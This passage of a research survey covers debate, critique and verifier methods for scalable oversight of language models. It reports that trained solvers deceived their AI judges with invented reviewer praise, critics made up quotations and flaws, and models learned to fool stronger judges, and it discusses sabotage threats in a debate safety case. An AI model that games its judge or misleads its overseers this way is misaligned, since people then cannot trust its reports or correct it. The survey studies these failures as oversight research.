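The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, and the 28 problems covered programming, formal mathematical proofs and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. When programming solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, larger samples made the judge more confident in the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. This effect, called judge hacking, appeared with a sample of only ten. Adding a critic stopped the decline in accuracy on programming and reduced judge hacking on proofs. On the puzzles, selecting by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points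 even without a critic.

A rebuttal round improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. This is consistent with the finding that rebuttals don't help judges assess fixed solutions, because selection favors solutions that exploit the judge, and an extra round may help expose them. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as long as a full debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

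The researchers then also strengthened the critic by selecting the critique that lowered the proposer's score the most. This made no measurable difference to accuracy. Self-play relies on both sides improving against each other, so the result is disappointing if it holds up. But with 28 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. On some tasks, an ordinary critic had also already removed most of the difficulty, which left little for a better one to add.

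Selecting among samples only partly substitutes for training, because a trained model could learn a trick that works on the judge across many questions, whereas selection treats each question separately. The debaters also had to write without thinking first, so critics often named several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

### Debate or a scaffolded grader

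Researchers use the word "debate" for several different arrangements. In the method that Yilun Du and others introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the group reaches its final answer by agreement or a vote. Kenton and colleagues note that a later study found this no better for reasoning tasks than a simple majority vote among the same number of answers. The method is a way of getting better answers from models. The copies do not compete before a judge, so it has no bearing on whether a weak judge can supervise a strong debater.

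It is less clear whether the proposer-critic format counts as debate. Michael wrote that Elasky and colleagues' version did not sound like adversarial debate and was "just" a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help marking answers. Michael argued that researchers need to test the adversarial setting for scalable oversight.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. At Kenton's suggestion, they had let the critic agree with the proposer to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They had also tried having two proposers defend rival solutions, but found that they had no reason to engage with each other when the judge assessed only their answers. For future training, they described a game in which the proposer and critic compete for reward when they disagree and get nothing when they agree, unless the agreed answer is wrong, in which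 case both lose.

Michael's description fits the experiments because they did not reward critics for winning. The roles are not the reason, since other versions of debate also let the players agree or have one player only test the other's claims. No critic in these experiments learned anything or gained by exposing a flaw. The critics found errors because developers had already trained them to be helpful, and a safety method can't take that helpfulness for granted.

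The proposed game would restore some of the incentive, but it has a weakness that a strictly zero-sum game avoids. A critic who sees a flaw but expects the judge to miss it would lose by objecting, while agreeing would guarantee a payoff of zero. The critic would therefore keep quiet about the errors the judge most needs to hear about. Elasky and colleagues want to train models on both this game and a zero-sum one, but warn that this may be expensive.

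## Training language models by debate

The 2018 proposal was a method of training, but the debaters in these experiments were not trained on the results of their debates. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to play so many debates that a user could eventually accept an agent's opening answer without a debate. The judge's verdicts were meant for training the agents, so showing that a judge can reach correct verdicts from transcripts establishes only one of the conditions for the plan.

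Training is also a harder test of the judge than a set of fixed transcripts, because the model learns to produce more of whatever fools the judge.

### Debaters trained on hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan made the first attempt to train debaters for scalable oversight in 2023, but it did not make the judge significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. It used the QuALITY stories again. The judge could not see the text, and each debater was assigned one of two answers. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then a reply.

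The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate transcripts from the earlier experiments with human and GPT-4 debaters, then debated against itself. At each turn, it wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each. They scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate. The model then learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech of each pair.

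The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on the human verdicts from those earlier experiments. This follows the 2018 plan quite closely, since Irving and colleagues expected a model that predicted human verdicts to decide most debates. The training also made the judge harder to fool. Before this training, GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

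With training, the debater's win rate against versions of itself from other training stages rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions also rose, by 4 percentage points, although Arnesen and colleagues had not rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate. When they trained consultants in the same way, the consultants became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate.

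The researchers then tested where debate's advantage came from. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the researchers averaged separate verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together. Debate differs from this last format only in that debaters can answer each other, and it reached 77%, so refutation added little. One-round debates, which contain no replies, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates.

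The debaters did learn to quote more, and by the end of training their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on a GPT-4o judge that had not been trained for the task. Their win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the judge they had trained against, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned tricks that suited the judge they had trained against.

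This is evidence that training works better with an opponent, but it comes from a task where the judge mainly needs evidence from a text it cannot see. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so they also learned to argue better for false ones, and the experiment could not show whether the model's own answers became more truthful.

### One model as solver and critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, measures the answers themselves. Its problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, and nothing is hidden from the judge except the players' private reasoning. One round of training works as follows:

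1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as the solver, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If r is the share of votes for the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
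5. Both roles' results adjust the one network that plays them.

The judge stayed fixed throughout training and, on its own, solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the model it supervised for most of the training. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the RLAIF runs, the judge voted on the solution without a critique. In the RLVR run, an automatic check against the answer key supplied the reward, so its result is a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

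To track judge hacking, they measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.63. If the model learns to make wrong answers convincing, and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.25, although the judge is still correct 73% of the time.

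Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's reliability fell steadily. The model's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The highest accuracies on the test problems were 72.6% for RLAIF, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR. With one more decimal, the performance gap recovered is:

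(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This gap is measured from the score of a model trained by the judge, whereas Burns and colleagues started from the weak supervisor's own score, so the 45% is not comparable with the earlier figures. Measured from the judge's 66.7%, RLAIF alone would have recovered 56% of the gap and debate 76%. The 45% is also imprecise because the upper limit comes from a single RLVR run. If a second run had peaked one point higher or lower, the result would have been 37% or 57%, respectively.

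Debate's peak accuracy is only two points higher than RLAIF's. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They care more about the plateau, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop RLAIF at the right moment.

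The runs used different training settings, which complicates the comparison. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover tricks, so these settings could have caused some of the delay in judge hacking. They are less likely to explain the higher peak or the difference in what the two solvers learned to write.

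### What the model learned with and without a critic

The solver without a critic learned to write the judge's opinion itself. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing whatever is left.

The solver answered 128. It counted the 2⁷ subsets of the first seven letters that might remain and assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive late in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 subsets gives 704. Below its wrong answer, the solver added invented remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

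This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also used an authoritative tone, took shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

The solver that faced a critic did not develop the impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it calculated the value at the edge of the range it had derived. The critic pointed out that no such numbers exist at this edge, because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution there. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contained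 a contradiction, and the judge worked through the algebra and sided with the solver.

Judge hacking also spread easily from one problem to another, and it began sooner when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. What the model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics it learned from the answer key. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a developer can't prevent judge hacking by making most tasks hard to hack, because the model could learn a trick on the rest and use it everywhere.

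Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered its peak accuracy and led to a faster decline. In preliminary runs, debates with draws or with a fixed critic were no better than RLAIF. The fixed-critic result conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimized one when selecting from many samples. A fixed critic may be enough when selecting from 20 solutions but not when training a solver, which has thousands of chances to learn how the critic behaves.

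### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further. With that rebuttal, training with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as ordinary debate with the normal judge.

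This result supports multi-round debate more than the tests on fixed solutions did, since rebuttals rarely changed a verdict in those tests. With the normal judge, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a rebuttal either. Rebuttals may be useful mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone, as debate was designed for.

The transcripts were less reassuring than the scores. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The solver replied in the same style. The judge somehow paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both, but neither player had learned to argue in the way the researchers hoped.

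In another set of runs, the researchers instructed the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer. At first it often obeyed, but clumsily, and once wrote where the judge could see it that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". It then learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Peak accuracy was about as high as in runs without the instruction. The solver learned this both with and without a critic, but with a critic, peak accuracy was higher and the judge stayed more reliable.

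When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic invented errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable, but the solver's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates where neither player was told to mislead the judge.

Kenton and colleagues describe these experiments as a fairly mild test. A model has no reason to keep following an instruction that lowers its reward. None of the experiments included a model with a harmful goal from earlier training. Such a model might behave well in debates to keep that goal.

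### How the critic hacked the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques kept getting longer because the judge was biased toward long ones, and the critic soon won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was right. Once the solver lost regardless of what it wrote, its reward no longer depended on the quality of its mathematics, and its accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

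They penalized critiques that went over a length limit. This kept the game balanced, but a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and a judge who doesn't understand the objection may accept a flawed solution. The limit also did not stop the bluster. Kenton and colleagues describe their critic demanding, in capital letters, that the judge recognize a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. With the highest limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although accuracy stayed stable.

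In some runs, the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it almost never conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack, because only attacks earned it any reward.

The order of play contributes to this, because the critic sees the solution before it writes and can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. The 2018 digit experiment had a similar imbalance. In the six-pixel version where the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

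A further experiment suggests that a lack of mathematical ability did not cause the critic's behavior. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to say whether solutions were right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They then rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and that critic improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. Either way, recognizing a correct solution and persuading the judge turned out to be separate skills, although the 2018 proposal assumed that strong players would have both.

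The debate rules may make an honest critic's job harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Pointing out the fault is therefore not always enough. The judge may have to solve the problem again, although much of debate's appeal was that the judge would only need to check one small step.

### Why another team saw hacking get worse

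A concurrent experiment by Wells and others (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a similar design but a more troubling result. The solver became more accurate during debate training, but judge hacking also increased. The critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with extra turns, the critic first called the solution correct and attacked it only in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

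The solver could improve under a judge like this because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts receive more reward than others, and this can remain informative even when most verdicts are wrong. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still receive five times as much reward on average. The risk is that this difference disappears, as apparently happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

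Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the task. The other team started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that had nearly mastered the team's mathematics problems and could already tell right solutions from wrong ones. To leave room for improvement, the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of words. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder problems, on which the model still had a lot to learn as both solver and critic. They also updated the whole network in training.

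This explanation is plausible. If a critic already finds most of the errors it can find, it mainly has persuasion left to learn. But nobody has tested the explanation by changing one factor at a time, and the word limits may matter just as much. Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the game on the same hard problems when it could write freely. Both experiments indicate that a critic with the last word and a reward for every rejection will look for ways to exploit the judge.

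### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

These designs use a simple exchange of solution and critique, without the recursive structure of the newer theoretical protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) report training models on prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true.

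Their claims took the form "this is the correct answer to this question about this story", with the stories again drawn from QuALITY. The prover and estimator began as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. When a debate reached a claim simple enough to check, a stronger commercial model checked it several times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth.

The estimator learned from these verdicts by reducing its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and giving 100% to every true claim and 0% to every false one would score 0. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

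Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its behavior barely differed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were only loosely connected to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had access to the story.

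Guan and Hou match these failures to four assumptions in the theory's proofs: an estimator with well-calibrated probabilities, stable arguments, players that respond well to each other, and a reliable source of truth at the bottom of the tree. In training, all four failed together. The checking model struggled to assess subclaims that drifted off topic, its inconsistent verdicts gave the estimator little to learn from, and a poor estimator gave the prover no clear errors to exploit.

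Guan and Hou call this a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and deny that it was merely a matter of scale. The evidence doesn't really support that denial. The models were small, the trees were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training. Since the prover barely changed, the experiment reveals little about what a prover would do once it had learned to play. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute prover-estimator debate, and they never tested whether it resists obfuscated arguments, which it was invented to do.

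The experiment does show that a good equilibrium doesn't help if training never gets near it. The paper suggests first training the estimator separately, on coherent subclaims with reliable labels, and only then letting the two players learn together.

### The 2018 game and the 2026 game

Kenton and colleagues' design has the strongest claim to be the 2018 proposal put into practice, but it changes several parts.

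| | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One network plays both sides and learns by self-play | The same |
| Reward | Whatever one side gains, the other loses | The same |
| What the players argue for | Answers of their own choice, which may be identical | The solver chooses an answer and the critic always gains from its rejection |
| Judge | A person, or a model of people's verdicts | A general-purpose language model |
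| People's work | Deciding who won | Writing the rules, auditing the results and revising the rules |
| Honesty | Expected of both players | Required only of the solver's first answer |
| What the user receives | An opening answer, with no debate | The solver's first answer, with no debate |
| Purpose | Learning what people want on tasks they can't judge alone | Preventing errors in supervision from teaching bad habits |

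The role of people has changed the most. Kenton and colleagues argue that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far too much for people to judge at the speed that training requires. Human values would instead influence training through the rules of the debate and checks on the outcome, much less directly than when a model learns from people's verdicts. A machine judge can easily apply a rule such as "decide whether the final answer is correct", but a rule about how to weigh competing values would leave most of the decisions to the judge.

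The 2026 game also differs from Irving and colleagues' game in letting the critic lie. Irving and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their game had "no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". In the 2026 game, a critic facing a correct solution can earn a reward only by misleading the judge or making minor faults seem serious. Kenton and colleagues accept this, comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They care about the critic's behavior only insofar as it improves the solver.

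That is harder to accept because the same network plays both roles, so the model that users receive has also had extensive practice at bluffing. The researchers mention that sharing a network may cause the two roles to interfere with each other's learning, but they did not test whether behavior learned as the critic appears elsewhere.

The question matters because they propose the method out of concern that a model rewarded for cheating may become worse in general. For example, a coding agent might find that it can change the tests its program is supposed to pass. If training rewards this often enough, the agent could learn that the ends justify the means and act accordingly in other work. Debate would help by catching the cheating before it earns a reward. By the same reasoning, rewarding a critic for invented quotations could also do harm. The experiments measured mathematical accuracy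 and the judge's reliability, so they provide no direct evidence of either the benefit or the harm.

Debate training also has to start early enough, because two players that already shared a goal in conflict with their developers' could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to begin with models that do not collude and use the competition to keep them from starting to collude.

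### Tasks without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers about stories, or mathematics problems that a program can check. Developers need debate most on tasks without known answers, and Kenton and colleagues regard extending debate to such tasks as the most important open question.

Some training on open-ended work is already called debate. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a panel of AI agents discusses research ideas from a smaller model and rewards those whose methods match a reference idea. This kind of debate only combines the agents' opinions, so it does not test the debate game proposed in 2018.

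A real test would need a measure of quality that plays no part in training. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge to grade the results, which would keep costs down. However, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained for long enough against an AI judge, learned to write in ways that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A rising grade from the more powerful judge could therefore mean better work or a trick that fools both judges.

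Human experts would be a better standard if they have far more time than the judge and don't know which training method produced which answer. For example, they could grade a sample of summaries after reading all the source material. Researchers could also plant known flaws in good answers, as Leike suggested, and check whether debate still detects them late in training. For forecasts, researchers could wait for the outcome.

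The comparison would have to run long enough for an ordinary RLAIF model to start exploiting its judge, because debate's main advantage in the mathematics experiments was that accuracy held up as training continued. The researchers would also have to decide when to stop without looking at the experts' grades, since the grades would otherwise serve as an answer key. Using equal learning rates, or adding a control run at the lower rate, would show how much of debate's advantage comes from the critic.

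Open-ended tasks would also make the judge's decision harder. The final answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, but every summary leaves something out, so a critic can always make a true complaint. The judge would have to decide how much the omission matters, and a critic could make trivial omissions sound serious. A test should therefore record whether the judge gives serious and trivial complaints their proper weight, as well as whether the summaries improve. To support the method's stated purpose, the test should also check for flattery, deception and tampering in work unrelated to the debates.

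## What developers and public institutes adopted

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its released models by debate or iterated amplification. Google DeepMind's debate training is still a research result on competition mathematics. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes two kinds of alignment training that his company uses in practice instead.

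One method is usually a form of RLAIF, in which the judge rewards actions that fit a set of preferences or written principles. The other relies on what the model has learned from its training text. Developers add texts chosen to encourage good behavior, or steer the model toward the better-behaved examples in its training text. Pachocki considers the first method effective on average but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. The second can fail if later training pushes the model toward very hard objectives and it learns to distort its well-meaning reasoning to reach them.

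Pachocki mentions neither debate nor amplification. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to think before it answers, but doesn't mention either method. Companies don't publish everything they do, so these omissions are only moderate evidence that OpenAI uses neither.

Anthropic had introduced a method of the first kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and is then trained with RLAIF. This addresses part of the 2018 problem because it gets more supervision from less human labor. But human judgement enters mainly through the list of principles, and no opponent argues that an answer breaks them.

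OpenAI does use a contest between AIs in training, but to teach a model to resist malicious instructions rather than to argue honestly. Another AI writes the instructions and hides some of them in material such as web pages. On OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, the model's success rate rose from 96.2% to 99.8%. Checking whether such an attack worked is much easier than checking whether an argument was honest, which may be why adversarial training spread to this use first.

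### Critics that help human raters

OpenAI came closer to the 2018 proposals when it trained models to criticize answers to help human raters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) lists both debate and amplification among earlier proposals built on the same idea, which is to train an AI on a helping task that people can judge, then have people use its help to judge something harder. This depends on the help being easier to check than the original work. For example, confirming that a line of code has a bug is easier than finding it.

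The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one case, the question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king who does everything himself, and the answer was a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the setting was a video game, and the revised answer added that the kingdom was in Minecraft. The models learned to write critiques by imitating human-written ones, without being rewarded for winning an argument.

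People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them with the model's help. With that help, they also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models were generally better at criticizing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well it could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew, and concluded that large models may still detect flaws that they don't put into words. This is a difficulty for debate, because detecting a flaw doesn't help the judge unless the critic can explain it.

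In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. Other people compared critiques of the code, and their comparisons supplied the reward for training a critic, CriticGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

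CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. People working with it invented fewer than it did alone, which supports keeping a person in the process. OpenAI said at the time that it was beginning to use such critics in the labeling work behind RLHF. That announcement is the nearest thing to adoption in this line of work, but it included no results from training a released model.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

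The critics had no opponent that was rewarded for deceiving the rater. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI added one in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained large models to solve grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that did so. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, using an answer key to label each as right or wrong, and began the next round.

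Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People given little time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's, although no person had taken part in the training. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. Training the helpful prover avoided this problem but improved accuracy only about half as much. A developer who wants solutions that people can follow may therefore have to accept a less capable model.

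The sneaky prover is like the liar in debate, but the two provers never respond to each other. The verifier therefore has to spot the deception without an honest player pointing it out. Training the verifier also requires known answers, so the method doesn't extend directly to work that nobody can check.

### A verifier and a check on the verifier

The clearest example from a released model is DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs. The company had given up on rewarding individual steps when it trained R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues returned to judging the reasoning itself, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and many theorems have no numerical answer to check.

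They first had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its grade. The verifier's reward was 1 − |predicted grade − mathematician's grade|, so it received 0.5 for predicting 0.5 when the mathematician had given the proof 0.

The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the problems it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, again starting from experts' grades, to judge whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. New expert grades would have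 been stronger evidence of the improvement in quality.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, because without special training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Leaving aside a check on format, the reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-analysis

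If the verifier grades a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 for admitting this and explaining the flaw well, and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. A proof with minor errors earns 0.62 with a good, honest analysis and at most 0.50 if the model claims perfection. The model earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it hands in the proof.

As the proofs improved, people needed more time to grade them, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading. They ran many copies of the verifier on each proof and used several meta-verifications to check every problem the copies reported. A proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no copy found a valid problem. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grades replaced human ones, and they agreed well with experts'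 grades in spot checks.

With a lot of computing power, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these final proofs, so the results don't depend on grades from the verifier used to train the model.

The meta-verifier adds one of the further rounds of criticism described in Irving and colleagues' levels of supervision. The grading also resembles amplification, because many copies of a model working slowly produce the labels used to train the next version. But the verifier is rewarded for accuracy regardless of who benefits, so it has no reason to condemn a good proof as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. Rewarding accuracy requires trustworthy grades at the start, which experts could provide for olympiad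 proofs.

| | Critique models | Prover-verifier training | DeepSeek's verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Research, with a start on use in labeling in 2024 | Research | Used to train a released mathematics model |
| Problem | Shared: raters miss flaws | Imitated with a small verifier and known answers | Partly shared: experts can grade proofs, but slowly |
| Structure | A critic, with no reply | A liar and an honest solver who never meet | Criticism of proofs and of the criticism |
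| Training rule | Imitation or human ratings of critiques | One role gains by deceiving the verifier | Rewards for accuracy, then new labels from many checks |
| Human judgement | People give the final ratings | Absent from training, except through the answer key | Experts at first, automatic grades later |
| Guarantee | None | Only for idealized versions of the game | None |

### Plans to automate the research

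In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a team that aimed to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have many copies do the remaining work. It would use scalable oversight to provide a training signal where people couldn't judge the results. It would also test how training generalized and search for hidden bad behavior.

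Debate and amplification were proposed in 2018 as ways to train AI systems on whatever tasks people wanted done. OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan required oversight good enough only to train AI systems to do alignment research, and those systems would then find better methods.

The team published its experiments on weak-to-strong generalization that December. In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, both leaders left and OpenAI closed it. According to Longterm Wiki, Leike and others cited concern that the company was putting capabilities ahead of its safety culture. Leike moved to Anthropic. Some of the research the team had planned still came out in the two months after the team closed, in the papers on CriticGPT and prover-verifier games, which both list Leike as a co-author.

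Developers also kept the goal of automating alignment research. Pachocki says OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Anthropic cites the 2023 plan in its 2026 work on automated alignment researchers. In that work, AI agents found ways to reduce known failures such as deception, and the best method did better than ideas from experienced human researchers. However, the agents could measure their progress on safety benchmarks, so nobody had to judge their ideas directly.

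Google DeepMind kept more of the original idea in its plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues set out the company's approach and use "amplified oversight" to mean methods that help people supervise AI on work they couldn't judge alone. Oversight should come as near as possible to the judgment of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had plenty of time to think, a standard close to Christiano's ideal of a person with unlimited help. Debate is a leading candidate for reaching that standard. Kenton and colleagues carried out one part of this research plan in debate experiments published in 2026.

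Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) also listed debate between AIs as a possible way to extend human supervision. Neither company appears to have said in 2026 that it uses such a method to develop the models it releases.

### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving is chief scientist, has made debate a central part of its alignment research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use.

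The imagined system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in a sealed data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data center. Another copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Questions that involve value judgements are excluded, which makes the judge's task easier but leaves out much of what people were supposed to teach the AI under the approach proposed in 2018.

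The case for the agent depends on four claims. The letter ε stands for the largest share of the agent's answers and actions that may be wrong.

| Claim | Support offered | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game | A proof that suitable players exist, and signs that more training gains little | **Very weak:** no reliable way to show that a model hasn't held back good strategies |
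| 2. At that equilibrium, at most ε of the answers are wrong | Proofs about the debate protocol, and trial debates with people | **Very weak:** arguments must be stable, and human judges must be free of serious systematic error |
| 3. The error rate stays below ε in use | Training continues throughout, with the same reward | Fails where a few errors could do great harm |
| 4. Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster | The sealed data center, its resets and repeated checks of each paper | Subtle sabotage, or copies that coordinate across resets |

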